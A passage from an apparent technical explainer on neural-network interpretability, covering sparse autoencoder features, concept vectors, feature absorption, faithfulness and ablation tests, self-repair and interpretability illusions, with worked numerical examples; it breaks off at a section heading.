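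Marks and colleagues also tested whether people could use the features to remove an unwanted concept. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses in biographies where gender perfectly predicted the profession. A person then looked at the features that mattered to the classifier and chose which to remove. For example, the person removed a feature that responded to words about women and made "husband" and "née" more likely, but kept one that responded to words about nursing.

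On biographies in which gender no longer predicted profession, the classifier's accuracy at predicting profession rose from 61.9 to 88.5 per cent. Its agreement with gender fell from 87.4 to 54.0 per cent, close to chance. This is stronger evidence that the features carried the concepts people saw in them than a heatmap would be, because the researchers changed the hidden layer directly.

The scores depend on the SAE, and another SAE trained on the same activations might divide them differently. Marks and colleagues use the scores mainly to select features for circuits, while Arora and colleagues use neurons in their circuits instead.

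### Directions from examples of a concept

An SAE's features need interpreting after training. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced, starts from a concept that a person chooses. To study stripes, a researcher collects striped images and random images and trains a linear classifier to tell their activation vectors apart. The concept vector h is at right angles to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped examples. TCAV then computes the directional derivative

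sensitivity to the concept = h·c

where c is the gradient of an output such as "zebra". The final TCAV score is the fraction of images on which this number is positive.

The derivative is only one of the two parts of a relevance score. It measures how the output would change if the activation vector moved a little further along h, not how much the concept contributed to the present output. The output for an image without stripes can be highly sensitive to stripes, although the image's relevance score for stripes should be zero. The TCAV score also counts only how many sensitivities are positive, so a tiny positive sensitivity on every image gives the same score as a large one.

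A more basic problem is that the direction that best detects a concept may differ from the direction that carries it. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) applied this distinction to concept vectors, drawing on Stefan Haufe and colleagues' 2014 work on brain recordings.

Suppose unit 1 has activation t + n and unit 2 has activation n, where t is the strength of stripes in an image and n is the brightness of its background, which is unrelated to stripes. Stripes affect only unit 1, so they shift the activations along the direction (1, 0). But unit 1 alone is a poor detector of stripes, because brightness raises it too. A good classifier subtracts unit 2 from unit 1, which leaves t. Its weights, and therefore the concept vector, are (1, −1).

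If the output is a_1 + a_2, then c = (1, 1) and adding stripes raises the output, but the derivative along (1, −1) is 0. If the output is a_2 alone, adding stripes has no effect, but the derivative along (1, −1) is −1. The derivative along the carrying direction is correct in both cases.

A full relevance score needs both directions. If w is the detecting direction and d is the carrying direction, each with a suitable length, the concept's score is

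score of the concept = (w·a)(d·c)

For the output a_1 + a_2, this gives t, the true contribution of stripes. Using the carrying direction for both parts would give t + n, which is unit 1's relevance score. So a unit's score can misstate a concept's contribution even when the concept affects no other unit.

An SAE already separates the direction that measures a feature from the direction that carries it, since it calculates f_i with the encoder weights and adds the feature back along the decoder weights. Chormai and colleagues do something similar when they score overlapping concept vectors from a set of classifiers. They measure each concept with its classifier and calculate the carrying directions from the whole set using a pseudo-inverse, a generalisation of the matrix inverse.

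The accuracy of this method depends on which detectors are in the set. In the example, the detectors (1, −1) for stripes and (0, 1) for brightness together give the correct carrying directions, (1, 0) and (1, 1). With the stripe detector alone, the method gives (0.5, −0.5), which points the same way as the detector instead of along the correct direction, (1, 0).

Pahde and colleagues use the data to estimate the direction that carries a concept. If the concept is either present or absent in each image, they subtract the average activation vector of the images without it from the average of those with it. Multiplying an existing classifier's weights by the covariance matrix of the activations and dividing by the variance of the classifier's output also gives such a direction. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* uses this calculation, which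 it credits to Haufe and colleagues, to find which brain areas contributed to a decoder's decisions.

To test their estimate, Pahde and colleagues made pairs of images that differed only in one concept, such as a timestamp on a photograph of skin. They treated the difference between the two activation vectors as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, on three datasets, the difference of averages was closer to the true direction than the classifier's weights were. The classifier's weights were better at separating images with the concept from images without it. The test suits the difference of averages because both are differences between activation vectors, but it does measure how adding the concept changes the layer's activations.

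They also drew artificial birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as the wings, with the other parts chosen at random. A network that recognises the classes has to use those parts, so TCAV scores should be far from 0.5, the value that indicates no influence. With the carrying directions, the scores were as far from 0.5 as possible on all three networks tested, but with the classifiers' weights this happened only on ResNet18. The measure ignores the sign, so sensitivity in the wrong direction would also count as success.

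In a more demanding test, Pahde and colleagues retrained skin-cancer classifiers with a penalty on sensitivity along the concept vector for timestamps. In VGG16, the timestamp's share of the relevance in the input image fell from 62 to 26 per cent when the concept vector was the carrying direction, but only to 55 per cent when it was the weights of a standard support vector machine classifier.

The results for ResNet18 were less clear. The timestamp's share of relevance barely changed with either vector. Accuracy on images that all had timestamps rose from 54 to 73 per cent with the carrying direction and to 59 per cent with the classifier's weights. But accuracy on clean images fell from 84 to 76 per cent with the carrying direction and to 82 per cent with the classifier's weights.

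Pahde and colleagues still recommend using the classifier's weights to decide whether a concept is present. Their estimate of the direction that carries a concept also includes part of any other concept that tends to occur with it. If striped animals usually stand in bright light, for example, images with stripes are brighter on average, so the estimated direction for stripes includes some brightness. Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated concepts to future research.

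## Are learned feature directions better defined than neurons?

After a ReLU, the architecture determines which units a layer has, but an SAE has to learn the directions in its dictionary. The dictionary also has more directions than the layer has dimensions, so the same activation vector can be written as a weighted sum of them in many ways.

### One activation vector, many decompositions

Take a layer with two dimensions and a dictionary with three directions, d_1 = (1, 0), d_2 = (0, 1) and d_3 = (0.6, 0.8). The activation vector a = (3, 4) equals 5 d_3, but it also equals 3 d_1 + 4 d_2. Let the sensitivities be c = (0.6, 0.8). A feature's score is its strength multiplied by the sensitivity along its direction, which gives:

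| Decomposition of a | Score of d_1 | Score of d_2 | Score of d_3 | Total | Sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 d_3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 d_1 + 4 d_2 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| 1.5 d_1 + 2 d_2 + 2.5 d_3 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 5 | 6 |

We can give d_3 any score from 0 to 5 by mixing the first two decompositions in other proportions. We can't determine from the network's output which decomposition is right, because they all add up to the same activation vector and the later layers receive only that vector.

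Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are trained for sparsity, so they favour 5 d_3 over the equivalent 3 d_1 + 4 d_2. Some penalise the sum of the strengths, which is 5 rather than 7. Others limit the number of active features, which is one rather than two. Favouring 5 d_3 is sensible if few concepts are present at once, but SAEs would still do so if the input contained the concepts of d_1 and d_2 in strengths 3 and 4.

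Sparsity can sometimes leave only one possible answer. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use a result from sparse coding theory that depends on the "spark condition", which requires that no two different combinations of at most k directions give the same vector. The small dictionary meets this condition for k = 1 but not for k = 2, since 5 d_3 and 3 d_1 + 4 d_2 are the same vector.

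If two dictionaries of the same size both meet the condition, and both reproduce a suitable set of activation vectors exactly with at most k directions per vector, they must be identical apart from the order and scale of their directions. But the proof uses 940,800 vectors for only 16 directions with 3 active at a time. Real SAEs have thousands of directions and don't reproduce activations exactly, so we have to measure whether different SAEs find the same features.

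### Do two training runs find the same features?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the outputs of one MLP in Pythia-160M, a small language model. The SAEs had 32,768 features each and were trained on the same text in the same order, differing only in their random starting weights.

Paulo and Belrose then paired the features one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, each time choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The SAEs shared 42 per cent of their features. Two larger SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent.

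Comparing more runs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of the features in one run still appeared in none of the others. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one that fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so an interpretable feature may not appear in another run.

Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They also pair features one to one, but they measure the average cosine between paired decoder directions, ignoring sign. They reached 0.80 on Pythia-160M's residual stream with TopK SAEs, which keep only the k strongest features on each input.

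The average cosine can be 0.80 even if fewer than 80 per cent of the features match. For example, 60 per cent of the pairs could have a cosine of 0.98 and the rest 0.53. The actual distribution was better, with 83 per cent of pairs above 0.58. But Song and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement, and their SAEs were half the size of those used by Paulo and Belrose, who found that smaller SAEs agree more.

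Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs the most consistent, while Paulo and Belrose found them less consistent than ReLU SAEs trained with a penalty on the sum of activation strengths.

Agreement also depends on how often a feature fires. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, the average cosine similarity was 0.51 for the rarest features and 0.96 for the most common. A relevance score for a rare concept is therefore less likely to be reproduced with another SAE.

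Training runs can disagree even when each one finds the right features. Song and colleagues made artificial data from 80 known directions and trained SAEs with 160 features on it. The learned features matched the true directions with an average cosine of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. When an SAE has more features than there are true directions, runs can all find the true directions and still differ in their spare features.

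Good reconstruction does not guarantee that SAEs learn the same features either. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens (words or word fragments). SAEs trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference. But for one type of SAE on Google's language model Gemma 2 2B, only 2 per cent of features closely matched the reference after training on 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent did after 50 million.

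According to Ghosh and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues found that features that change between runs tend to lie in small subspaces that stay the same. If so, the total relevance of such a subspace could be reproducible even if the way it is divided among features is not. In the small example, the scores of the three directions always add up to 5.

### Larger dictionaries and smaller parts

Researchers must also choose how many features an SAE has. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature can be broken into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity by comparing SAEs of different sizes.

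Leask and colleagues' first method, SAE stitching, adds a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the smaller SAE was missing some information. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE probably already had that information, so the reconstruction now includes it twice. In that case, they replace the feature's closest counterparts in the smaller SAE with the new feature.

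In SAEs trained on GPT-2's residual stream, adding a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one tended to improve the smaller SAE if the feature's cosine similarity with each feature already there was below 0.7. By that threshold, 657 of the 1,536 features in one SAE had no close counterpart in an SAE half its size. One of these 657 features fired on the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE is therefore incomplete, and any relevance that "make sure" has must be assigned to the smaller SAE's other features or to its error term.

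To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It represented each of the 49,152 directions using about four entries from a dictionary of 2,304. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance.

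The parts are clearly related to the features, but they explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions. The Einstein feature may therefore contain something that its parts don't capture. Even if a direction can be broken into parts, a later layer may still use it as a whole.

Leask and colleagues use an example to explain why larger SAEs might learn combinations of features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can learn all nine combinations and needs only one active feature, so it is sparser. If the output depends only on colour, the relevance goes to "blue" in the small SAE and to "blue square" in the large one.

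### Splitting and absorption

Larger SAEs often divide a broad feature into narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for a capital "L". Splitting does little harm to relevance scores if someone notices it, because adding the two scores gives the relevance of the letter.

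Chanin and colleagues also describe a more serious problem, feature absorption, in which a specific feature partly replaces a general one. Let "starts with S" have the direction (1, 0) and "is the word *short*" have the direction (0, 1). Both concepts are present on the word "short", so a = (1, 1). If the output is the model's answer for the word's first letter, c might be (1, 0).

An SAE with one feature for each concept would give "starts with S" a score of 1 and "short" a score of 0. But it can use one fewer active feature by learning the direction (0.71, 0.71) for "short" and switching off "starts with S" on that word. The "short" feature then has a strength of 1.41 and gets the whole score of 1. Training favours this solution because the reconstruction is just as good and the sum of strengths falls from 2 to 1.41.

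Chanin and colleagues found this pattern in an early layer of Gemma 2 2B. One feature fired on most words starting with S, but not on "short". For that word, a feature specific to "short" had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. When they removed the "starts with S" part of the "short" feature's direction, the feature's effect almost disappeared.

The score of the "short" feature is causally accurate, because removing the feature changes the output. But the feature's label is misleading, because the letter is the part that matters.

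Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. They tested only first letters. But in their toy model, absorption appeared just because one concept was present only when another was, and many ordinary concepts are related this way, such as "dog" and "animal". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that in the extreme case, where two features always occur together, no training objective based only on reconstruction can reliably separate them.

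Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for missed cases without choosing concepts in advance. They gave a language model texts on which a feature fired, asked it to write similar ones, and checked whether the feature fired on those too. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts. People compared a sample of the missed texts with the originals and judged 79 per cent of the sample indistinguishable from the originals.

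Most interpretable features did well on this test, but Tian and colleagues had to leave out many rare or context-dependent features, and average sensitivity fell as SAEs got wider. When a feature fails to fire, its score is zero whether or not its concept affected the output, so a zero score is weak evidence that the concept was irrelevant.

### Comparing SAEs with random directions

Individual units outperformed randomly rotated axes in several earlier experiments. If the usual evaluations of SAEs show that they have found the network's own features, SAEs should also outperform a similar random baseline.

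In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on artificial data built from known directions. They made 100-dimensional activation vectors from 3,200 directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave four types of SAE the correct number of features and level of sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, the SAEs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. But TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the true directions, and the other three types recovered 7 to 9 per cent. The SAEs mostly found the most common directions.

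When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them and the others recovered almost none. This supports Song and colleagues' preference for TopK, at least when the level of sparsity is known.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B and compared them with three restricted versions. The first had fixed, random decoder directions. The second had a fixed, random encoder, except for the thresholds at which features fire. In the third, called "soft-frozen", the decoder directions could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

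The soft-frozen version did almost as well as an ordinary SAE. In one comparison on Gemma, it explained 79 per cent of the variance, compared with 85 per cent for the ordinary SAE. In another, its average interpretability score was 0.88, compared with 0.90. It also matched or beat the ordinary SAE in a test of editing facts, such as which country Paris is in, without changing other facts about the same subject.

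The fully frozen versions were usually worse. They explained only 58 and 60 per cent of the variance, and the one with fixed decoder directions scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary SAEs. But they scored nearly as well as ordinary SAEs on a test of whether a single feature can identify a given concept, and in one setting fixed random directions matched the ordinary SAE at 0.70.

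The near-tie with the soft-frozen version is less damaging than it sounds, because its directions don't stay random. Each can turn up to 37 degrees from its starting point (a cosine of 0.8), so one that starts at right angles to a concept can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. Two random directions in this layer of Gemma typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so even this limited movement can add a lot of information.

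The result shows that an SAE can score well on these tests even if its directions don't closely match the network's own. Korznikov and colleagues present it as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general.

### The most active features

The average quality of an SAE's features can hide problems in the most important ones. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined more than 600 SAEs and ranked the features in each by "dominance", a feature's average share of the total activation.

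The researchers measured how well a feature fits a single description by having a language model describe it from example texts. A language model then used the description to rank three new texts by how strongly they activated the feature. The ranking was exactly right 61.8 per cent of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1 per cent for the others, compared with about 17 per cent for guessing. The difference between the two groups was small and did not appear in two of the seven types of SAE.

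The results for redundancy were clearer. Zhang and Wang called two features redundant if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7, about the same threshold that Paulo and Belrose used to match features between runs. In the median SAE, features in the most dominant quarter had, on average, 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature.

Some redundant features represent the same direction in different contexts. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one feature fired on "the" and another on possessive words such as "whose". They rarely fired together, but their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74. Adding either direction to the activations raised the model's probability of predicting the same word by similar amounts.

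Splitting one direction between several features can distort rankings based on average relevance. Suppose a direction contributes 4 to the output on every input. A single feature for that direction would have an average score of 4. If two features each cover a different half of the inputs, each would average 2, and both might fall below the cutoff for inclusion in a circuit.

Zhang and Wang measure dominance by activation, not relevance, although they describe dominant features as the ones that contribute most to the model's computation. Their results are a reason to check features with high relevance scores for redundancy, but don't show that redundancy affects those features most.

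### When no single decomposition is right

Even a perfect SAE might not have a single correct decomposition to find, because a network can represent many concepts as directions without its activation vector being the sum of those directions.

Suppose d_1 is sweetness, d_2 is sourness and d_3 is lemonade, with the same directions as before. For a = (3, 4), the dot products with the three directions are 3, 4 and 5. The next layer might use all three concepts, for example sweetness to predict "sugar" and lemonade to predict "ice". But 3 d_1 + 4 d_2 + 5 d_3 is (6, 8), twice the activation vector. Halving all three strengths gives the right sum, but then none of them equals the number that the next layer uses.

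The best decomposition now depends on the output, but an SAE uses the same decomposition for every output. For "ice", c is (0.6, 0.8), and 5 d_3 correctly gives all the relevance to lemonade. For "sugar", c is (1, 0), and 5 d_3 gives lemonade a score of 3, although the output uses only sweetness. The decomposition 3 d_1 + 4 d_2 would give sweetness a score of 3 and sourness a score of 0.

One objection is that the real features here are sweetness and sourness, and that lemonade is not a separate concept because the network represents it only as a mixture of these flavours. For instance, the network couldn't represent lemonade that isn't sweet.

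But with fifty flavours instead of two, explaining "ice" in terms of flavours could take fifty small contributions, even though the network uses a single direction. An explanation that allowed both kinds of feature would be simpler, although the features' strengths would no longer add up to the activation vector. The example shows that such a network is possible, but doesn't show how common this is in trained networks.

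### Useful without being unique

SAEs can still be useful. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating their features as a pragmatic way to divide up activations, rather than as a list of everything the model uses. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the size of an SAE to suit the task. Marks and colleagues made their classifier much better at predicting professions by removing gender-related features, and the improvement did not depend on another SAE finding the same features.

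The same defence works for relevance scores if they are treated as predictions of the effect of removing a feature. Such a prediction can be accurate even if another SAE divides the activations differently.

The defence does not work for claims about how much a concept contributed, because another SAE might assign that contribution to a broader feature, a narrower one or several at once. The number of features with high scores also depends on the SAE. Song and colleagues accept that a decomposition can be useful without being universal, but argue that scientific claims need features that have been shown to be stable.

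By this standard, neurons after a ReLU are better defined than SAE features. Two researchers who apply the same attribution method to the same network will get the same neuron scores, but if each trains an SAE, their feature scores may differ. SAE features can still be easier to interpret. Their scores also stay the same when the axes of the residual stream are rotated, while the scores of individual coordinates change.

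Researchers can test a claim about a concept by repeating the analysis with SAEs from other runs and of other sizes. They would need to compare groups of related features as well as single ones, since a concept may be split across several features. Rare features are the least consistent between runs, so the network may still use a concept that fails this test.

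## What does a faithfulness test show once a basis has been chosen?

Training a second SAE can show whether a direction is stable, but not whether its relevance score is accurate. Researchers check accuracy with faithfulness tests. A good result is often not evidence that the network computes with the chosen units or directions, because any other basis would have passed too.

### The standard test

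In the usual faithfulness test, a researcher ranks a layer's units by relevance score, ablates them one after another starting with the highest-scoring, and records the output each time. If the scores are accurate, the output should fall quickly at first. The reverse version keeps the top k units and ablates the rest, so the output should rise quickly as k grows. Both versions produce a curve of output against the number of units ablated or kept.

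To compare circuits, Marks and colleagues put the output on a common scale. Let m be a measure of the model's behaviour, such as how strongly it prefers "are" to "is". They write m(M) for its average value in the intact model, m(∅) for its value when everything is ablated, and m(C) for its value when everything outside the circuit C is ablated. Then

faithfulness of C = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

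A circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour scores 1, and a circuit that does no better than an empty one scores 0. To measure completeness, they apply the same formula to everything outside the circuit:

completeness score of C = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here M∖C is the model without the circuit, and a lower score is better. If the rest of the model can still do the task, the circuit is incomplete.

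In the small example with a = (3, 1) and the output a_1 + a_2, a circuit that contains only unit 1 has a faithfulness of 3/4, and the rest of the layer, which is unit 2, has a faithfulness of 1/4.

### A linear readout passes in every basis

Suppose the layers after the one we score are linear, so that the output is a·c plus a constant. To ablate a direction u of length 1, we set the activation vector's coordinate along u to zero, which changes a to a − (u·a)u. The new output is

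a·c − (u·a)(u·c) + constant

Ablating u lowers the output by exactly (u·a)(u·c), which is the relevance score of u. If we ablate several orthogonal directions, removing one leaves the coordinates along the others unchanged, so the drops add up. The scores therefore predict the effect of every ablation perfectly. The proof uses only the fact that the basis directions are orthonormal.

The four bases from the earlier rotation table illustrate this. The output starts at 4 in each case.

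| Rotation of the axes | Scores | Output after ablating the top direction | Output after ablating both | Faithfulness of the top direction alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (the unit basis) | 3 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 45° | 4 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| about −13.3° | 2 and 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| about 31.7° | 4.24 and −0.24 | −0.24 | 0 | 1.06 |

All four sets of scores are completely accurate, so we can't use their accuracy to determine which basis is right. Measuring completeness doesn't help either. With a linear readout, the rest of the layer contributes whatever the circuit doesn't, so the completeness score is always 1 minus the faithfulness.

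SAE features pass the faithfulness test for the same reason. If we write the activation vector as a sum of parts, removing any part p lowers a linear output by p·c. A dictionary of random directions would also pass if we count the reconstruction error as one of the parts.

The scores have to use the same reference point as the ablation. If the researcher replaces activations with those in a vector r, such as the average activations or those from another input, the output changes by (u·(a − r))(u·c). A score computed from zero would then be wrong, but one computed from r is again exact in every orthonormal basis.

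In many image classifiers, the readout from the last hidden layer is exactly linear, because a single matrix maps that layer to the class scores. In a ReLU network, the readout from any layer is also linear plus a constant within each of the polytopes that Black and colleagues describe. Changing one unit among thousands may keep the activation vector inside its polytope or move it only slightly outside, so a high correlation between relevance scores and the effects of single-unit ablations is weak evidence for the unit basis.

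### What a steeper curve shows

The bases in the table differ in how fast the output falls. A steep curve shows that the relevance is concentrated in a few directions, but we can make the curve steep by choosing the basis for that purpose.

For a linear readout, we only need to point the first axis along c. Every other axis is then at right angles to c and has a score of zero. Since c is the same for every input, this one direction has a faithfulness of 1 on all inputs. The earlier argument that short lists are stronger evidence if one fixed basis gives them on many inputs therefore applies only when the readout is nonlinear or there is a range of different outputs.

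Even a test on several outputs may not show which features the network used. If a classifier has ten classes and a linear readout from a layer of 512 units, at most ten directions in that layer determine all ten class scores. We could ablate the other 502 directions without changing any prediction. But we can get the ten directions straight from the readout weights, without learning whether the network recognised a zebra by its stripes or its shape.

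### Nonlinear readouts make the test more informative

When later layers are nonlinear, scores can be accurate in one basis and inaccurate in another. Suppose each unit contributes only the amount by which it exceeds 1, so the output is ReLU(a_1 − 1) + ReLU(a_2 − 1). With a = (3, 1), the output is 2. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the units scores of 2 and 0, which match the drops in output when each unit is ablated alone.

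After a 45-degree rotation, the scores are 1.33 and 0.67, but the ablation effects are still 2 and 0. The scores are now wrong because the readout treats the two units separately, and each rotated direction involves both.

If scores predict ablation effects much better in one basis than in others, that is some evidence that the later layers process the directions in that basis independently. It isn't evidence that each direction carries one concept, since a unit that responds to both cats and cars could pass this test perfectly.

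Nonlinearity also allows redundancy. Suppose the output is a_1 + a_2, capped at 1, and a = (1, 1). Ablating either unit alone has no effect, but ablating both reduces the output to 0. A circuit with only unit 1 has a perfect faithfulness of 1. The completeness score shows that this circuit omits a relevant unit, because unit 2 alone also has a faithfulness of 1.

This redundancy depends on the basis. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the whole activation vector lies along the first direction. Ablating that direction reduces the output to 0, and ablating the other does nothing. A researcher who ablated the original units one at a time would miss this essential direction and find nothing important in the layer.

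### When later layers compensate

Ablating part of a network can also change what its later layers do. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 prompts that required factual knowledge, such as which sport a person plays.

They measured each layer's importance in two ways, both using the logit of the model's highest-scoring next token (its score before the model converts scores to probabilities). The direct effect is what the layer adds to that logit through the residual stream, without passing through later layers. The total effect is how much the logit changes when they replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts and recompute the later layers.

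For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablating a layer can also damage later layers that depend on it. When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the preferred token's logit, also lowered it less. At middle layers, these responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

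Self-repair can completely hide a component's importance. Suppose a component x contributes 5 to the output, and a backup contributes 0 while x has its normal value and 5 otherwise. Setting x to zero leaves the output at 5, so ablation gives x no importance, although x supplied the entire output in the intact network.

A relevance score can fail an ablation test and still describe the intact network correctly, because other components can compensate after the ablation. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether responsibility belongs to the component that has the effect in the intact network or to those that compensate. For a particular input, it seems better to credit the component that was active on that input. But the score then no longer predicts the effect of removing that component.

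Self-repair doesn't alter direct effects, but testing scores against them would remove the nonlinearity that could have distinguished one basis from another. Direct effects on the logits are linear once the final normalisation factor is held fixed, as it was in this study, so scores for them would pass in every orthonormal basis of the residual stream.

The experiments ablated whole layers, so they don't show how strongly a model compensates for the loss of one unit or direction. Compensation was incomplete, so a total effect well above zero is still informative, but one near zero is much harder to interpret.

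### A variable that the unit basis misses

The tests so far compare scores with ablations. A stricter test starts from a hypothesis about the algorithm the network carries out. If the algorithm has an intermediate variable, copying that variable's value from one input to another should change the network's output as the algorithm predicts.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a small network that fails this test in the unit basis and passes after a rotation. The network takes two inputs, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and decides whether both are true. The hidden layer rotates the input by 20 degrees. The output is h_1 + h_2 − 1.8, and a positive output means "true".

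| Input | h_1 | h_2 | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | false |
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

The hypothesis is that the network stores the truth of each input separately and then combines them. Suppose unit 1 stores the first input. If we run the network on (0, 1) but give unit 1 the value it has on (1, 1), the network should behave as if both inputs were true. The output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means "false", so the hypothesis fails.

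But if we rotate the hidden layer back by 20 degrees, its first and second coordinates equal the first and second inputs. Copying the first coordinate from (1, 1) now gives 0.08, or "true", and every other swap works too. The earlier test missed these variables because it treated each unit as a separate variable. The hidden layer has no activation function, so nothing in the network makes the unit basis special.

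A standard ablation test would not have revealed the mistake. On the input (1, 1), the units score 0.60 and 1.28. Because the readout is linear, zeroing either unit lowers the output by exactly its score, so the scores pass the test. But the first input contributes 1.28 and the second 0.60, so anyone who read the unit scores as the contributions of the corresponding inputs would get them backwards.

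Geiger and colleagues find such rotations with distributed alignment search (DAS). The method rotates the activations of two inputs, copies some of the rotated coordinates from one to the other, and rotates the result back. It uses gradient descent to adjust the rotation so that the outputs match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. The share of swaps that match is called the interchange intervention accuracy. In a trained network that compared two pairs of objects, DAS found a rotation with 100 per cent accuracy.

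A failed test in the unit basis is weak evidence that a network lacks a variable. But searching over many rotations also makes it easier to find a direction that passes the test for the wrong reason.

### A direction that passes without carrying the signal

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates that risk with a network that copies its input x to its output. The hidden layer is h = (x, 0, x) and the output is y = 2h_2 + h_3. Unit 3 carries x to the output. Unit 1 also varies with x but has no effect on the output. Unit 2 could affect the output, but it is always zero.

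Now suppose we copy activations from an input x' to an input x along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2. Its coordinate on x' is larger by (x' − x)/√2, and moving that far along the direction adds (x' − x)/2 to both units. The hidden layer becomes

h = ((x + x')/2, (x' − x)/2, x)

and the output is 2 × (x' − x)/2 + x = x'. For example, with x = 1 and x' = 5, the hidden layer is (3, 2, 1) and the output is 5. The patch has exactly the same effect as copying unit 3, although unit 3 hasn't changed.

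To pass, a direction must have a coordinate that differs between the two inputs, and it must affect the output. This direction gets the first property from unit 1 and the second from unit 2. Makelov and colleagues call unit 1 "causally disconnected" and unit 2 "dormant", and they describe the result as an interpretability illusion.

The rotation formula gives the same result. For the change from x to x', units 1 and 2 each have a score of zero, but the direction (1, 1) in their plane scores x' − x and the direction (1, −1) scores −(x' − x). These two large scores sum to zero, and patching only one direction removes the cancellation.

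### The illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real model, GPT-2 Small, using sentences in which two people appear and one then gives something to the other. The model has to name the recipient, and its answer depends partly on whether the giver's name came first or second. Wang and colleagues had reported that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write this position to the residual stream and heads in layers 9 to 11 read it. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributes little.

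Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for the name's position in that MLP's activations and another in the residual stream just after it. They then patched each direction between sentences in which the names had swapped places. The table gives the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name over the other. A value above 100 per cent means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

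| What they patched | MLP activations | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation vector | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The disconnected part of the MLP direction is the part that the MLP's last matrix maps to zero. This matrix turns 3,072 activations into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect. No direction in the residual stream is fully disconnected, so there they removed the part that has no effect on three of the heads reading the position.

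The residual direction keeps nearly all of its effect, while the MLP direction loses most of it. The MLP result is also inconsistent with the effect of patching the whole layer, since that patch slightly strengthened the model's preference for the correct name. These results match the toy network if units 1 and 2 represent the MLP and unit 3 represents the residual stream that bypasses it. In the toy network, patching units 1 and 2 together has no effect on the output, but patching the direction halfway between them changes it completely.

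In the most informative control, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in the activations of an MLP with random weights and added the effect of the patch to the real MLP's output. This reduced the model's preference for the correct name even more than the original direction had. The random MLP had learned nothing about names, so a direction like this can exist simply because of where an MLP sits in the network.

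### Is it really an illusion?

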